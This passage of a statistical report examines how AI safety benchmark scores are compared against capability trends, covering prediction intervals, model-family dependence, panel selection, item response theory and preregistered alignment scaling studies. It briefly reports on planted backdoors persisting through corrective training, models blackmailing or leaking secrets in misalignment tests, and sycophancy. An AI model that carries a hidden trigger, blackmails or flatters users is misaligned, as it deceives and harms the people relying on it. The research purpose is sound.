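Here σ² is the variance of models around the trend line, n is the number of models in the panel, x is the new model's capability score, and x̄ is the panel's average. Sxx is the sum of the squared differences between the panel's capability scores and x̄. The 1 accounts for the new model's own scatter, 1/n for uncertainty about the height of the trend line, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. An error in the slope matters more the further a model is from the average, so frontier models have the least certain residuals.

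In the audit's published scores for 18 models, a line fitted to AgentHarm safety against GPQA rises by 0.23 points of safety, on a 100-point scale, for each GPQA point. The models scatter around the line with an SD of 21 points. For a new model at the panel's average GPQA score of 49%, the 95% prediction range is 46 points either side of the line. For a model that scores 94%, as the strongest models now do, the range is 57 points either side. That range runs from 9% to 124%, so even a perfect AgentHarm score wouldn't show that the model was safer than the trend predicts.

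Most of that width comes from scatter among models, which averages out over a group, but the error in the trend line does not average out. At a GPQA score of 94%, this error has an SD of 17 points and is the same for every new model with that score. Ten such models could all appear unusually safe because the line is too low there.

For a model that helped to fit the trend, the opposite problem arises, because it pulls the line towards itself. Its leverage measures how hard it pulls:

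h = 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx

Dividing a model's residual by 1 − h, where h is its leverage, gives its distance from a line fitted without it. Among the five invented models at the start of the report, E has the highest capability and a leverage of 0.2 + 400/1,000 = 0.6. Its residual is +2, but it scored 5 points above the line fitted to the other four models. Model C has middling capability and a leverage of 0.2, so its residual of +3 increases only to 3.75. E therefore ranks above C when each model is compared with a trend fitted to the others.

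In the audit's data, o3-mini has the highest GPQA score and a leverage of 0.30, compared with an average of 0.11. Removing o3-mini lowers the slope from 0.23 to 0.06, while removing Llama-3.1-8B instead raises it to 0.48. Llama-3.1-8B may have scored well on AgentHarm because it was too weak to finish the tasks. The standard error of the slope is 0.37, so none of these estimates differs reliably from zero.

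### Why ten variants are not ten observations

Suppose an analyst adds ten fine-tuned variants of one base model to the panel. They share most of their knowledge and perhaps much of their safety behaviour, so the tenth adds little to the first. If each family contributes m models and ρ is the correlation between members of a family, n models give about as much information about an average as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

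independent ones. This number is the effective sample size, and the denominator is the design effect. With ρ = 0.7, ten variants are worth about 1.4 models.

The same calculation applies to test results that share questions. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of sycophancy in Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171, so the design effect was 5.15 and the effective sample size about 1,716. The paper's intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow because they treated all responses as independent. Its main effects kept the same direction in a calculation that allowed for the repeated prompts.

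For the slope of a trend, the design effect is roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ_x·ρ_r, where m is the number of models per family, ρ_x is the within-family correlation of capability scores and ρ_r is that of residuals. Suppose 40 models come from eight developers with five each, and half the variance in capability is between developers. If 57% of the residual variance is also between developers, close to the audit's estimate for jailbreaks, the 40 models provide about as much information about the slope as 19 independent ones. Variants of very different sizes provide more information about the slope than variants of one size, because their capability scores differ more, but they mainly show the trend for their own training recipe. Ren and colleagues chose a range of model types to avoid favouring one architecture, yet almost a third of their chat models came from the Qwen-1.5 series.

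The choice of benchmark questions also tends to help or hurt related models together. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how models' scores would move together if a leaderboard had drawn different questions. The median correlation was 0.71 within 12 families, compared with 0.50 between models from different developers. After removing the effect common to all models, members of a family still share about 40% of the remaining variation, and averaging over the family doesn't remove that shared part.

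There is no standard value of ρ. In one family of five fine-tuned Qwen models, Yang and Chen estimated a correlation of 0.46 when they resampled individual questions, but 0.92 when they resampled whole MMLU subjects. Resampling by question assumes that questions on the same subject are independent, while resampling by subject allows for a model family being good or bad at the whole subject.

Linguists have a similar problem, because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) splits each language's value into a part shared by its family and a part specific to that language, and estimates a separate correlation for each part. It treats a language with no known relatives as a family of one, and an analyst might treat a developer with a single model the same way.

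### Leaving out developers and resampling them

A simple check for dependence is to remove one developer at a time and recalculate. When Wang and colleagues did this, the +0.02 correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm ranged from −0.22 to +0.39, so its sign depended on which developers they included. On the same 20 models, capability had a correlation of +0.60 with task success and −0.41 with misalignment safety, a difference of −1.00. That difference was much more stable under the same check, ranging from −1.16 to −0.90.

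Such a check shows only what happens when one developer is missing, so its range isn't a confidence interval. To get an interval, analysts can use a cluster bootstrap. For a panel with eight developers, they draw eight with replacement, keep all the models of each developer drawn, and recalculate the correlation. They repeat this many times and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval. They draw whole developers because drawing single models would treat related models as independent.

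Resampling developers instead of models can change a conclusion. In the audit, AgentHarm had a stronger adjusted correlation with jailbreak safety than with misalignment safety, by 0.59. The interval for that difference was +0.07 to +1.10 when the auditors resampled models, but 0.00 to +1.10 when they resampled developers.

Eight or nine developers are too few for resampling by developer to work well. An average resample of eight contains about five different developers. OpenAI made six of the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks, while four developers made one each. About a third of resamples would contain no OpenAI models, and others would contain all six several times. With so few groups, the intervals tend to be too narrow. For the stable difference of −1.00, the interval was −1.48 to −0.49 when the auditors resampled models and −1.49 to −0.59 when they resampled developers.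 The second is slightly narrower, although it should allow for more uncertainty. Wang and colleagues treat these intervals as descriptions of how sensitive their results are, rather than as calibrated tests.

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) shuffles scores within model families to check whether a correlation across models comes entirely from differences between families. If the real correlation is no stronger than those in the shuffled data, the panel gives no evidence of a relation within families. A family with only one model can't contribute to the test.

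### Which models get into a panel

Some results change more than random sampling is likely to explain. The correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU was 0.85 on the audit's first nine models and 0.16 on 20 models. The approximate interval for the first figure is 0.43 to 0.97, so random sampling would seldom produce a drop that large. Probably either the first nine models differed from the later ones, or the early correlation was noticed among many results because it was extreme.

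Models enter a panel because they are public, the researchers can afford to run them, and the test software works with them. Selecting models by capability alone doesn't bias the slope of a straight trend when the analyst measures capability accurately, though a narrower range of capability makes the slope less certain. Selecting models by safety does bias the slope. Suppose developers in the running example released only models with above-average safety scores. A model with low capability would then need an unusually high u, or luck, to be released. Among the public models, the slope of safety on true capability would be about 0.43 instead of 0.6, however many of them the analyst tested.

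Excluding models for technical failures can also skew which models remain. On InjecAgent, the rate of valid output rose with capability (a correlation of +0.55), so exclusion would mostly remove weaker models. The audit required 90% valid output on R-Judge but not on InjecAgent. Applying the same rule to InjecAgent would leave eight of its 22 models, remove all five with robustness below 40%, and narrow the range of scores from 17–99% to 60–99%.

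Failures sometimes remove strong models instead. DeepSeek-R1 has no capability score in the audit because its long answers to GPQA were unstable. GPT-5 gave valid verdicts on only 20% of R-Judge records. Kimi-K2.6 and two Nemotron-3 models produced too few usable answers to the capability tests or reasoned without stopping. Wang and colleagues excluded models based on technical records, without using their safety results, which prevents them from choosing models to suit a conclusion. This rule doesn't make the remaining models representative if the ability to produce usable output is related to safety.

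To see how much missing results could matter, the auditors filled in AgentHarm scores for Command-R and Qwen-2.5-7B, which had failed to complete the test, using every pair of values on a fine grid. The adjusted correlation between AgentHarm and jailbreak safety, originally +0.72, then ranged from +0.46 to +0.78. But if both models had scored 0.90, the interval from resampling developers would have run from −0.22 to +0.90, so the two missing scores can determine whether the interval includes zero.

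Developers also select models before outsiders can test them. Yang and Chen cite a documented case in which Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a public comparison platform and released the best. Suppose a developer in the running example privately tests 27 equally good variants and publishes the one with the highest safety score. If the test errors were independent, that score would be too high by about 8 points on average. If the errors had a correlation of 0.7, the excess would be 4.4 points, because the errors of closely related variants differ less from one another. Choosing the variant with the highest capability score would instead lower the residual, since luck on the capability test raises the predicted safety score.

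Yang and Chen examined 394 gaps between neighbouring models from different developers on the Open LLM Leaderboard. For 391 of them, the evidence didn't show that the higher-ranked model was better, even before any allowance for private selection. Private selection therefore isn't the main problem for most leaderboard comparisons. Small differences in capability rank are also a poor reason to expect a difference in safety.

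### A relation that the selected models can hide

Developers usually publish only the final model from a training run. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, show how this kind of selection can hide a trade-off between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. They used tissue images from several hospitals and ten networks that differed only in the random seed of their original training. They retrained the last layer of each network with ten new seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers.

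Within nearly every group that shared an original network, more training raised accuracy on familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one. The original networks also differed widely in their accuracy on the new hospital. When the researchers plotted only the classifiers trained for ten passes, with all the groups together, the points formed a vertical band with no visible trade-off. A method that trained classifiers to rely on different features made the trade-off much clearer, because it produced a wider range of accuracies.

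Teney and colleagues found inverse relations to some extent on four of five further datasets. They argue that earlier studies missed such relations because they tested many architectures, which often behave alike, and left out other kinds of variation. They also warn that choosing models by ordinary accuracy will miss the most robust ones when accuracy and robustness conflict. If language model developers choose which checkpoint to release mainly by capability, researchers who study only the public models could likewise miss that a less capable checkpoint was safer. The experiments didn't involve chat models or safety benchmarks, so they show only that this can happen.

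### The objection that a chosen panel can lower a correlation

The forum post *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) summarizes *Safetywashing* and advises researchers to work on safety problems that greater capability won't solve. In the comments, shash42 objected that a correlation across existing models reflects the history of AI more than it reflects the benchmark. Newer models tend to be more capable, and they may also have received more safety training because safety research had advanced by their release. Capability and safety would then rise together even if capability had no effect on safety.

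The correlation between a safety benchmark and capability could also change with developers' habits. WMDP tests for knowledge that could help someone make weapons, and Ren and colleagues score models with less of it as safer. These scores had correlations with capability between −81% and −88%, so more capable models tended to score as less safe. If developers began removing this knowledge from their strongest models, the correlation could become positive without any change to the test. Researchers could also make a benchmark look independent of capability by including more models with safety treatments.

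The five invented models, whose capability and safety ranks have a correlation of 0.9, illustrate the last point. If we add two weak but heavily safety-trained models, one scoring 35 on capability and 80 on safety and the other scoring 45 and 78, the correlation falls to 0.21. The new models also raise the left end of the fitted line, so model A's residual drops from +1 to about −10.

In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations don't show an intrinsic or causal connection, and that they depend on both the capability tests and the set of models. adamk wrote that the paper doesn't claim the correlations will persist in more capable models or in models with new safety techniques, but treats them as a practical starting point for asking which safety problems will remain as models grow. An earlier draft put more emphasis on model classes (groups trained with the same mix of techniques), and adamk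 thought the method made most sense within one class or even one family.

That reply narrows the claim considerably. A correlation within one class is less likely to mix the effect of capability with that of a change in safety methods, but few classes contain enough models to estimate it well. A company also can't use it to judge how a model from another class should compare. The post includes an example of a correlation that changed, in which TruthfulQA seemed less closely related to scale among weaker models than among later ones. *Safetywashing* recommends reassessing the correlations regularly as training techniques change.

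### From 21 models to 40

The audit's extension shows how hard it is to confirm such a change. Across the original 21 models, capability correlated at −0.44 with misalignment safety, which suggested that more capable models were more likely to blackmail or leak secrets. Wang and colleagues added 19 models in two stages. The table uses capability scores rescaled on the combined panel, which slightly changes the −0.44 figure.

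| Models | Number | Correlation of capability with misalignment safety |
|---|---|---|
| Original panel | 21 | −0.45 |
| First additions | 6 | +0.54 |
| Second additions | 13 | +0.01 |
| All additions | 19 | +0.07 |
| Combined panel | 40 | −0.16 |

The correlation was 0.27 higher on the combined panel than on the original one, with a 95% interval for the change of −0.25 to +0.78. That interval includes zero, so chance could explain the whole difference, but it also includes a change large enough to turn a clear negative relation into a positive one. The correlation between capability and jailbreak safety rose by a similar amount, from +0.08 to +0.34, and the interval for that change also includes zero.

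Before the second stage, the auditors predicted that the combined correlation would lie between −0.20 and +0.25 and that its interval would exclude −0.44. The estimate of −0.16 was in the predicted range, but its interval, −0.54 to +0.22, included −0.44. The prediction was also easier to meet because the auditors had already seen two thirds of the combined panel, made up of the original 21 results and the first additions.

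A different mix of developers doesn't seem to explain the movement. The auditors drew sets of 21 models from the combined panel, keeping the original number from each developer, and the median correlation was −0.17. Newer models may really follow a different trend, but 19 additional models are too few to establish that.

### What population the trend describes

An analyst could treat a panel of models as a complete list. If the question is how the audit's 18 models compare with one another, those models are the whole population, so there is measurement error but no sampling error. Wang and colleagues describe several of their correlations as facts about a fixed set of models. A residual is then how far a model scored above or below the line fitted to that set.

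Standard errors and significance tests describe how much the trend would vary across new panels drawn at random from a larger population of similar models, such as all those that developers might have produced with current methods. Nobody can list that population or sample from it at random. The calculations are still useful as a minimum estimate of uncertainty, since a trend that random sampling alone could easily reverse is a weak basis for judging any model. Selection and shared training add uncertainty that the usual formulas leave out.

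The analyst also has to decide how much weight to give each model. Most fits weight every model equally, so a developer that releases six variants has six times the influence of one that releases a single model. In the audit's data, the slope of AgentHarm safety on GPQA is +0.23 when each model has equal weight. Averaging each developer's models first, then weighting the eight developers equally, changes the slope to −0.04, partly because OpenAI's six models rank in the same order on both tests. Weighting models by how many people use them would give another slope, which a company studying the harm that users encounter might prefer.

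Future models don't belong to any of these populations. Judging next year's models by an existing trend assumes that developers will keep the same relation between capability and safety training, which they may be trying to change. If every developer adopts a better safety method next year, all the new models will have positive residuals from the old trend. Refitting the trend to the new models alone would bring their average residual back to zero and hide the improvement.

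## Joint models and study designs that avoid the residual

Each correction described so far assumes that the other problems have already been fixed, so corrections applied one after another can interfere. Suppose that in the running example three quarters of the variance in true capability lies between families, and that all families are equally safe for their capability. An analyst adds family intercepts, so the slope is estimated only from the narrower range of capability within families. This lowers λ from 0.8 to 0.5 and the fitted slope from 0.48 to 0.3. The analyst then corrects for noise by dividing by 0.8, the reliability of the whole panel, and gets 0.375 instead of the true slope of 0.6. Two families 20 points apart in capability now appear to differ by 4.5 points of safety, compared with 2.4 points if the analyst had made neither correction.

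Transforming scores to straighten a trend can also interfere with the noise correction. On the logit scale, the error variance of a 500-question capability test is about five times larger for a model scoring 95% than for one scoring 50%, so no single λ is right for every model in the panel.

### One model for both sets of scores

A joint model estimates the capability scores, the trend, the family effects and the noise together. For AI model i in family f, one version is

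right answers on capability test k ~ Binomial(n_k, p_ik), with logit(p_ik) = a_k(θ_i − b_k)

safe answers ~ Binomial(n_S, q_i), with logit(q_i) = α_f + βθ_i + u_i

α_f = α₀ + γm_f + v_f

The symbol θ_i stands for the unobserved true capability of model i. Capability test k has n_k questions and difficulty b_k, and a_k measures how sharply its results respond to capability. In the safety equation, β is the within-family slope, m_f is the family's average capability, and γ lets more capable families be safer or less safe than β alone implies. The terms v_f and u_i, both with a mean of zero, are differences between families and between models that capability doesn't explain.

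The analyst fits all three lines at once, so uncertainty about θ_i carries over into u_i. An AI model with a poorly measured capability gets a wide range of plausible values for u_i instead of one misleadingly exact residual. Because the safety equation is written in terms of counts of answers, it can also handle perfect scores. The analyst can compare two developers at equal capability using the difference between their α_f, and can compare an AI model with others in its family using u_i.

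Much of the gain comes from having several capability tests. In the running example, using three capability tests instead of one raises u's share of the residual variance from 36% to 48% if the tests' errors are independent. Perfect knowledge of capability would raise it to 61%.

Jerzak and Jessee treat joint estimation as the standard for judging simpler methods, wherever it is feasible. Joint estimation needs an explicit probability model linking capability to the test results, which a first principal component doesn't supply. They also warn against a popular shortcut, in which the analyst draws many plausible capability values for each case, fits the trend to each set of draws and averages the slopes. The values are drawn without using the safety data, and drawing them adds noise. In the running example, one SD of a drawn value corresponds to only 9.6 points of safety, compared with 10.7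 for the measured score, so the shortcut flattens the trend more than using the measured score without correction would.

### What the data must contain

Capability has no natural unit, so the analyst has to fix its scale, usually by setting the mean to 0 and the SD to 1 and having higher values mean more capable. Everything else must be estimated from the data.

Three capability tests with independent errors are enough to work out how well each one measures what they share. If the correlations between tests 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3 are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, the reliability of test 1 as a measure of the shared ability is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81. The same calculation gives 0.64 and 0.49 for tests 2 and 3. With only two tests, like MMLU and GPQA in the audit by Wang and colleagues, the safety score has to serve as the third, and the capability estimate shifts towards whatever best predicts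 safety. In either case, "capability" means only what the tests have in common.

Separating u_i from chance requires repeated runs or a second safety test. The binomial distribution accounts for chance on individual questions, but if a provider's settings lowered a model's score for a whole run, the joint model would include the drop in u_i. Estimating the family terms requires several families with overlapping ranges of capability and several models in each. Some strong models must score below the ceiling, or the assumed curve will determine the upper part of the trend.

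Few panels meet all these conditions. When a panel doesn't, a Bayesian fit relies on its priors and can look precise even where the data contribute almost nothing. The analyst can check for this by refitting with different priors. If a model's u_i changes from positive to negative, the panel has too little information to determine its sign. A joint model also doesn't correct for how models were selected into the panel unless the analyst adds an equation for selection.

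### Item response theory

The capability equation above is a version of a model from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It usually applies to single questions, called items. In the two-parameter form, the probability that model m passes item j is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_j(θ_m − b_j)))

The difficulty b_j is the ability at which a model passes item j half the time. The discrimination a_j determines how quickly the chance of passing rises around that point. If the discrimination is 2, a model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty passes 88% of the time, and a model one unit below passes 12% of the time. If it is 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the item gives much less information about which model is stronger.

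An item's information about ability is a_j² × P × (1 − P), where a_j is the item's discrimination and P is the model's probability of passing it. The sum over a test's items gives the precision of the model's estimated ability. When a model's ability equals the item difficulty, an item with a discrimination of 2 provides as much information as 16 items with a discrimination of 0.5. For a model three units above the difficulty, the item with a discrimination of 2 provides only about 1% of its maximum information, because nearly every such model passes it. A test near its ceiling therefore produces ability estimates with large standard errors, which a plain percentage score does not show.

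Estimating these parameters from a small panel is difficult. If an item splits the panel perfectly into strong and weak models, its best-fitting discrimination is infinite. The usual remedy is a prior that shrinks extreme estimates.

### What item-level studies have found

The largest study of this kind on safety is *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026). They ran eight safety benchmarks, with 5,255 questions in total, on 192 chat models and fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately. They then looked for common factors behind the eight abilities, using the 134 models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three 77%.

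Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the first factor refusal strictness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, are at one end, and OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless ones, is at the other. TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer form a truthfulness factor, which is almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness (0.01). AdvBench and Health-ORSC form a third factor, contextual harm, which correlates with refusal strictness at 0.65. The case for exactly three factors is not strong, because one common criterion and one of the measures in a fit to all the questions at once both supported two. The conclusion they regard as secure is that there are at least two.

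When adjusting a combined safety score, the benchmarks' opposite scoring directions matter more than the number of factors. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard had an average correlation of −0.18 with one another when none was reversed, and +0.78 when OR-Bench-Hard was reversed. Subtracting a capability trend from the average of the unreversed scores would leave a residual in which strict refusal counts both for and against a model.

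The study also provides evidence on two sources of noise. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the item model to random halves of the panel, the 25 most discriminating AdvBench items in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other, compared with 68% when the model used priors. When the researchers collected answers from the same providers' models again, the pass-or-fail results changed on a median of 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer questions but 25% of TruthfulQA questions, whose automatic grader is sensitive to small changes in wording. Many of these changes may cancel in a total score, but they are a good reason to repeat the runs.

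All eight benchmarks are safety benchmarks, so the study can't show how much of each factor is capability. The truthfulness factor is the most likely to reflect capability, because TruthfulQA correlated strongly with capability in *Safetywashing*. Fitting in two stages also leaves measurement error in the ability estimates, which shrinks the correlations between them.

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, comes closer to a joint model because it includes both kinds of test. It uses results from 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from six reasoning and ten safety benchmarks. Without using benchmark labels, the method found two main dimensions, general reasoning and safety. In the published results, safety benchmarks correlate negatively with the safety dimension, probably because the direction of a fitted dimension is arbitrary. The table reverses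 those signs so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | Correlation with reasoning | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest (harmful and harmless requests) | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ (social stereotypes) | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP (dangerous knowledge, reversed) | −0.89 | −0.21 |

BBQ requires a model to keep track of who did what, and its scores behave like those of a reasoning test. A capability trend would account for about 72% of their variance. HarmBench scores mostly follow the safety dimension, except on the copyright questions, where they are more closely related to reasoning.

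Ai2 notes that the models all date from March 2025 or earlier and that other benchmarks might produce other dimensions. Such a dimension is also hard to use as an adjusted score, because when a statistical model's dimensions are derived from the data, rotating the axes changes every AI model's coordinates without changing any prediction. The amount of capability left in the "safety" dimension therefore depends partly on the convention for placing the axes. The joint model avoids this because researchers specify in advance which questions measure capability.

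A single benchmark may measure several abilities. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed the HarmBench answers of 81 models. A statistical model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and copyright requests predicted unseen answers better than any model with a single ability. A smaller advantage remained after they removed the copyright questions. Three other refusal tests had average pass rates of 92% to 94%, too high for an item-level analysis. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) also reports substantial ceiling effects on safety tests.

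None of this removes the dependence between related models. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reduced it by choosing 114 models whose patterns of right and wrong answers had pairwise correlations below 0.8. That rule drops near-duplicates but still allows correlations as high as 0.78.

### When the capability factor is mostly model size

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis (Kearns, 2025), argues that factor models of capability tests often recover a proxy for model size rather than an ability. Larger models do better on nearly everything, so size produces a dominant factor shared across tests. Scaling-law models, which predict performance from size or from principal components, treat benchmark scores as free of measurement error, so the abilities they extract fit the noise in those particular benchmarks.

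The thesis combines factor models with scaling laws. In the combined model, the size of an AI model helps predict several abilities, which in turn predict benchmark scores with error. On a large set of public leaderboard results, the combined model fitted better than the usual factor model on measures that penalize complexity, and the dominant size factor disappeared. It also predicted results on benchmarks outside the fitted set more accurately than the scaling-law approach did.

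*Safetywashing* reports a result consistent with the concern about size. Among chat models, MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, had a correlation of 78.7% with the paper's capability score and 79.8% with training compute. If a capability score mostly reflects size, a small model with excellent training data gets too low a predicted safety score and looks unusually safe. Kearns's model could help, but it needs each model's size, which most developers of closed models don't publish. The thesis also applies it to capability tests rather than safety tests.

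### Simulating a panel with no safety differences

An analyst can test any of these methods with a null simulation, which uses invented data where the right answer is zero. The procedure is as follows.

1. Invent a panel with the same number of models and families as the real one, and the same estimated range of true capability. The range of the measured scores is too wide, because it includes noise.
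2. Give each model exactly the safety that its capability implies, so that every u_i and every family effect is zero.
3. Generate test results with realistic errors, including luck on individual questions, shifts that affect whole runs, errors that a family shares, invalid outputs, floors and ceilings.
4. Apply the planned exclusions and run the planned analysis, including any step that picks the best-looking trend or benchmark.
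5. Record the largest residual, the spread of the residuals and the gaps between developers. Repeat the whole procedure several thousand times.
6. Check how often the invented panels produce results as large as the real ones.

With u set to zero in the running example, the residuals have an SD of 6.7 points, all from error. In panels of 20 models, the top residual then averages +12.5 and exceeds about +18.7 in one panel in 20. With the real differences in u restored, it exceeds that cutoff in only about 22% of panels. A test based on the spread of all 20 residuals is more sensitive, but it detects the differences only about 42% of the time. An analyst can estimate these detection rates before testing any models by adding a known safety effect to simulated panels, and then decide whether the study is worth running.

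The simulation's results depend on the assumed errors. If the analyst generates safety scores from the flattened slope of 0.48 instead of the true 0.6, the cutoff for the top residual falls from 18.7 to about 16.4, and too many models will seem exceptional. Errors shared within a model family also affect comparisons between developers. With five models per family, the gap between two equally safe families has an SD of 4.2 points if all errors are independent, and 6.0 if half of the capability error variance is shared within each family. Running the simulation under several plausible settings is therefore safer than relying on one.

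Stewart and colleagues used this approach to look for HarmBench questions that favoured OpenAI's or Anthropic's models after matching on refusal ability. They simulated 5,000 sets of answers with no differences between the developers and recorded the largest difference on any question in each set. They used a cutoff that only 5% of these largest differences exceeded, which accounts for the number of questions examined. In the real data, 13 of 398 questions exceeded the cutoff, but only one did when they matched models separately on each type of request. The simulation assumed that models' answers were independent of each other given their ability, but real models from one developer share training. They warn that this may have inflated the count of 13.

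### The same model with and without an intervention

A researcher who wants to know whether a safety method works may not need a trend across models. The alternative is to take one base model, apply the method to one copy and test both copies. In the notation of the running example, the difference between their safety scores is

effect of the method + 0.6 × (change in capability) + difference in noise

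The base model's capability, its u and everything it shares with its family cancel out in the difference between the two copies. With ten base models, independent test noise and a method that works equally well on all of them, the average effect has a standard error of 1.8 points. Comparing the residuals of ten treated models with those of ten different untreated models gives a standard error of 3.7 points, so that design would need about four times as many models for the same precision. Giving both copies the same questions reduces the noise further.

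The untreated copy should receive the same amount of ordinary training, because any extra training can change a safety score. The researcher also has to test capability afterwards. If the method lowers capability by five points, three points of the change in safety come from that loss. A company deploying the model cares about the total effect, while a researcher explaining how the method works would separate the change caused by lower capability from the rest.

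Paired tests estimate how much a method adds to particular base models, but unlike a leaderboard, they can't rank finished models from different developers. Outsiders can run these tests on open-weight models, but for closed models they need the developer to release versions with and without the method.

### Metrics that leave capability out

Another option is to define the safety metric so that being right more often doesn't improve it. Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, is a convenient example. The Brier score averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error groups answers by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

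RMS calibration error = √(Σ share of answers in group × (accuracy − confidence)²)

Lower is better for both. Suppose each of three models states the same confidence on every question.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, well calibrated | 90% | 90% | 0.090 | 0 |
| Weak, well calibrated | 60% | 60% | 0.240 | 0 |
| Strong, overconfident | 90% | 99% | 0.098 | 0.09 |

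The Brier score ranks the overconfident model far above the weak but well-calibrated one because it rewards accuracy. RMS calibration error ranks the overconfident model last. MASK, an honesty benchmark, also separates the property it measures from accuracy. It compares a model's statements with its beliefs, so a sincere mistake doesn't count as a lie.

Ren and colleagues prefer this kind of solution to a statistical adjustment because norms for controlling capability tend to erode, as they did in robustness research. An adjustment requires every later author to collect capability scores and accept a less flattering number, whereas a metric that ignores accuracy needs no further step. The argument has some force, but using such a metric is also a norm, and authors can still return to the Brier score.

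A metric whose formula leaves out accuracy can still correlate with capability, since stronger models may be better at judging their own certainty. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which benchmarks would be independent of capability, and recommend measuring the correlation each time. A low correlation doesn't make a metric good. A model that states 60% confidence on every question and is right 60% of the time has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

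### Preregistered measurements within model families

Instead of asking how safe larger models are, a researcher can ask how much work it takes to make them safe. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured this within families of models, with targets and decision rules registered in advance. The burden B is the corrective training a model of size N needs to reach a fixed safety target, and the assumed relation is

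B = a × N^α

With α = 0.6, a model ten times larger needs about four times as much corrective computing. If the training budget grows in proportion to model size, correction takes a shrinking share of it whenever α is below 1. Canale labels this case "scaling helps" and applies the label to a risk only if the whole interval for α is below 0.9.

The first study reanalysed public data on Pythia text classifiers of eight sizes, trained to resist adversarial attacks. The compute needed to reduce attack success to 10% on a spam-detection task grew with an exponent of 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). But the smallest model had 60 rounds of training against gradually stronger attacks and the largest had five, so the training recipe changed with size. Among the four smallest models, which shared a recipe, the interval was −0.37 to 0.87.

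For the second study, Canale trained Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters with the same recipe. Each run ended when the model met its target at two successive checkpoints with an MMLU score within two points of its starting score, so a correction that damaged capability didn't count. The intervals in the table account for the five analyses.

| Risk | Exponent | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
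| False answers on TruthfulQA | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | scaling helps |
| Risky stated dispositions, such as seeking power | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | scaling helps |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | undetermined |
| Planted backdoor, trigger known | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | undetermined |
| Planted backdoor, trigger unknown | none | none | undetermined |

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. Training on 128 to 256 examples that included the phrase removed the behaviour at every size. When the examples didn't include the phrase, the behaviour remained after 4,096 of them at four of the five sizes, which was too many failures to estimate an exponent.

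Sycophancy shows why the level of a risk and the effort needed to correct it should be measured separately. Before correction, the share of answers that agreed with the user rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest. But the 72-billion-parameter model typically needed no more examples to correct than those with 14 or 32 billion, once Canale had added two runs at the largest size that weren't in the registration.

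This design avoids comparing developers, but the line fitted across sizes still has some familiar problems. The false-answer rate before correction fell from 53% to 12% as models grew, so the largest model was already close to the 10% target, and its low burden partly reflects the capability it started with. In an exploratory check, Canale instead required each model to halve its own starting rate. The exponent rose from 0.09, measured comparably, to 0.57, and the result became undetermined.

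Curvature in the trend can also make a line fitted to small models predict too little work for large ones. If a burden combines problems that grow at different rates, the slowest-growing can dominate among small models and the fastest-growing among large ones. For stated dispositions, the exponent was 0.48 over all sizes but 0.71 from 3 billion parameters upward, and the estimated slope at the largest sizes was about 1.

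A preregistered replication on five Qwen3 models gave the same classification for both risks, with exponents of −0.53 for false answers and 0.30 for dispositions. The result for dispositions depended on the smallest model, which lost capability during correction and never met the target. Without that model, the exponent was 0.85 and its interval extended above 1.

Precision is also limited. Canale calculates that estimating an exponent to within ±0.1 from eight model sizes spanning a factor of about 160 requires measuring the burden at each size to within about 19%. In the Pythia study, the typical scatter was about three times that on the logarithmic scale. The Qwen tests used two-choice questions, and the 2,000 sycophancy items came from only 55 underlying questions. The burden also counts only corrective training, not the work of discovering what needs correcting, which the backdoor experiment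 suggests could be harder.
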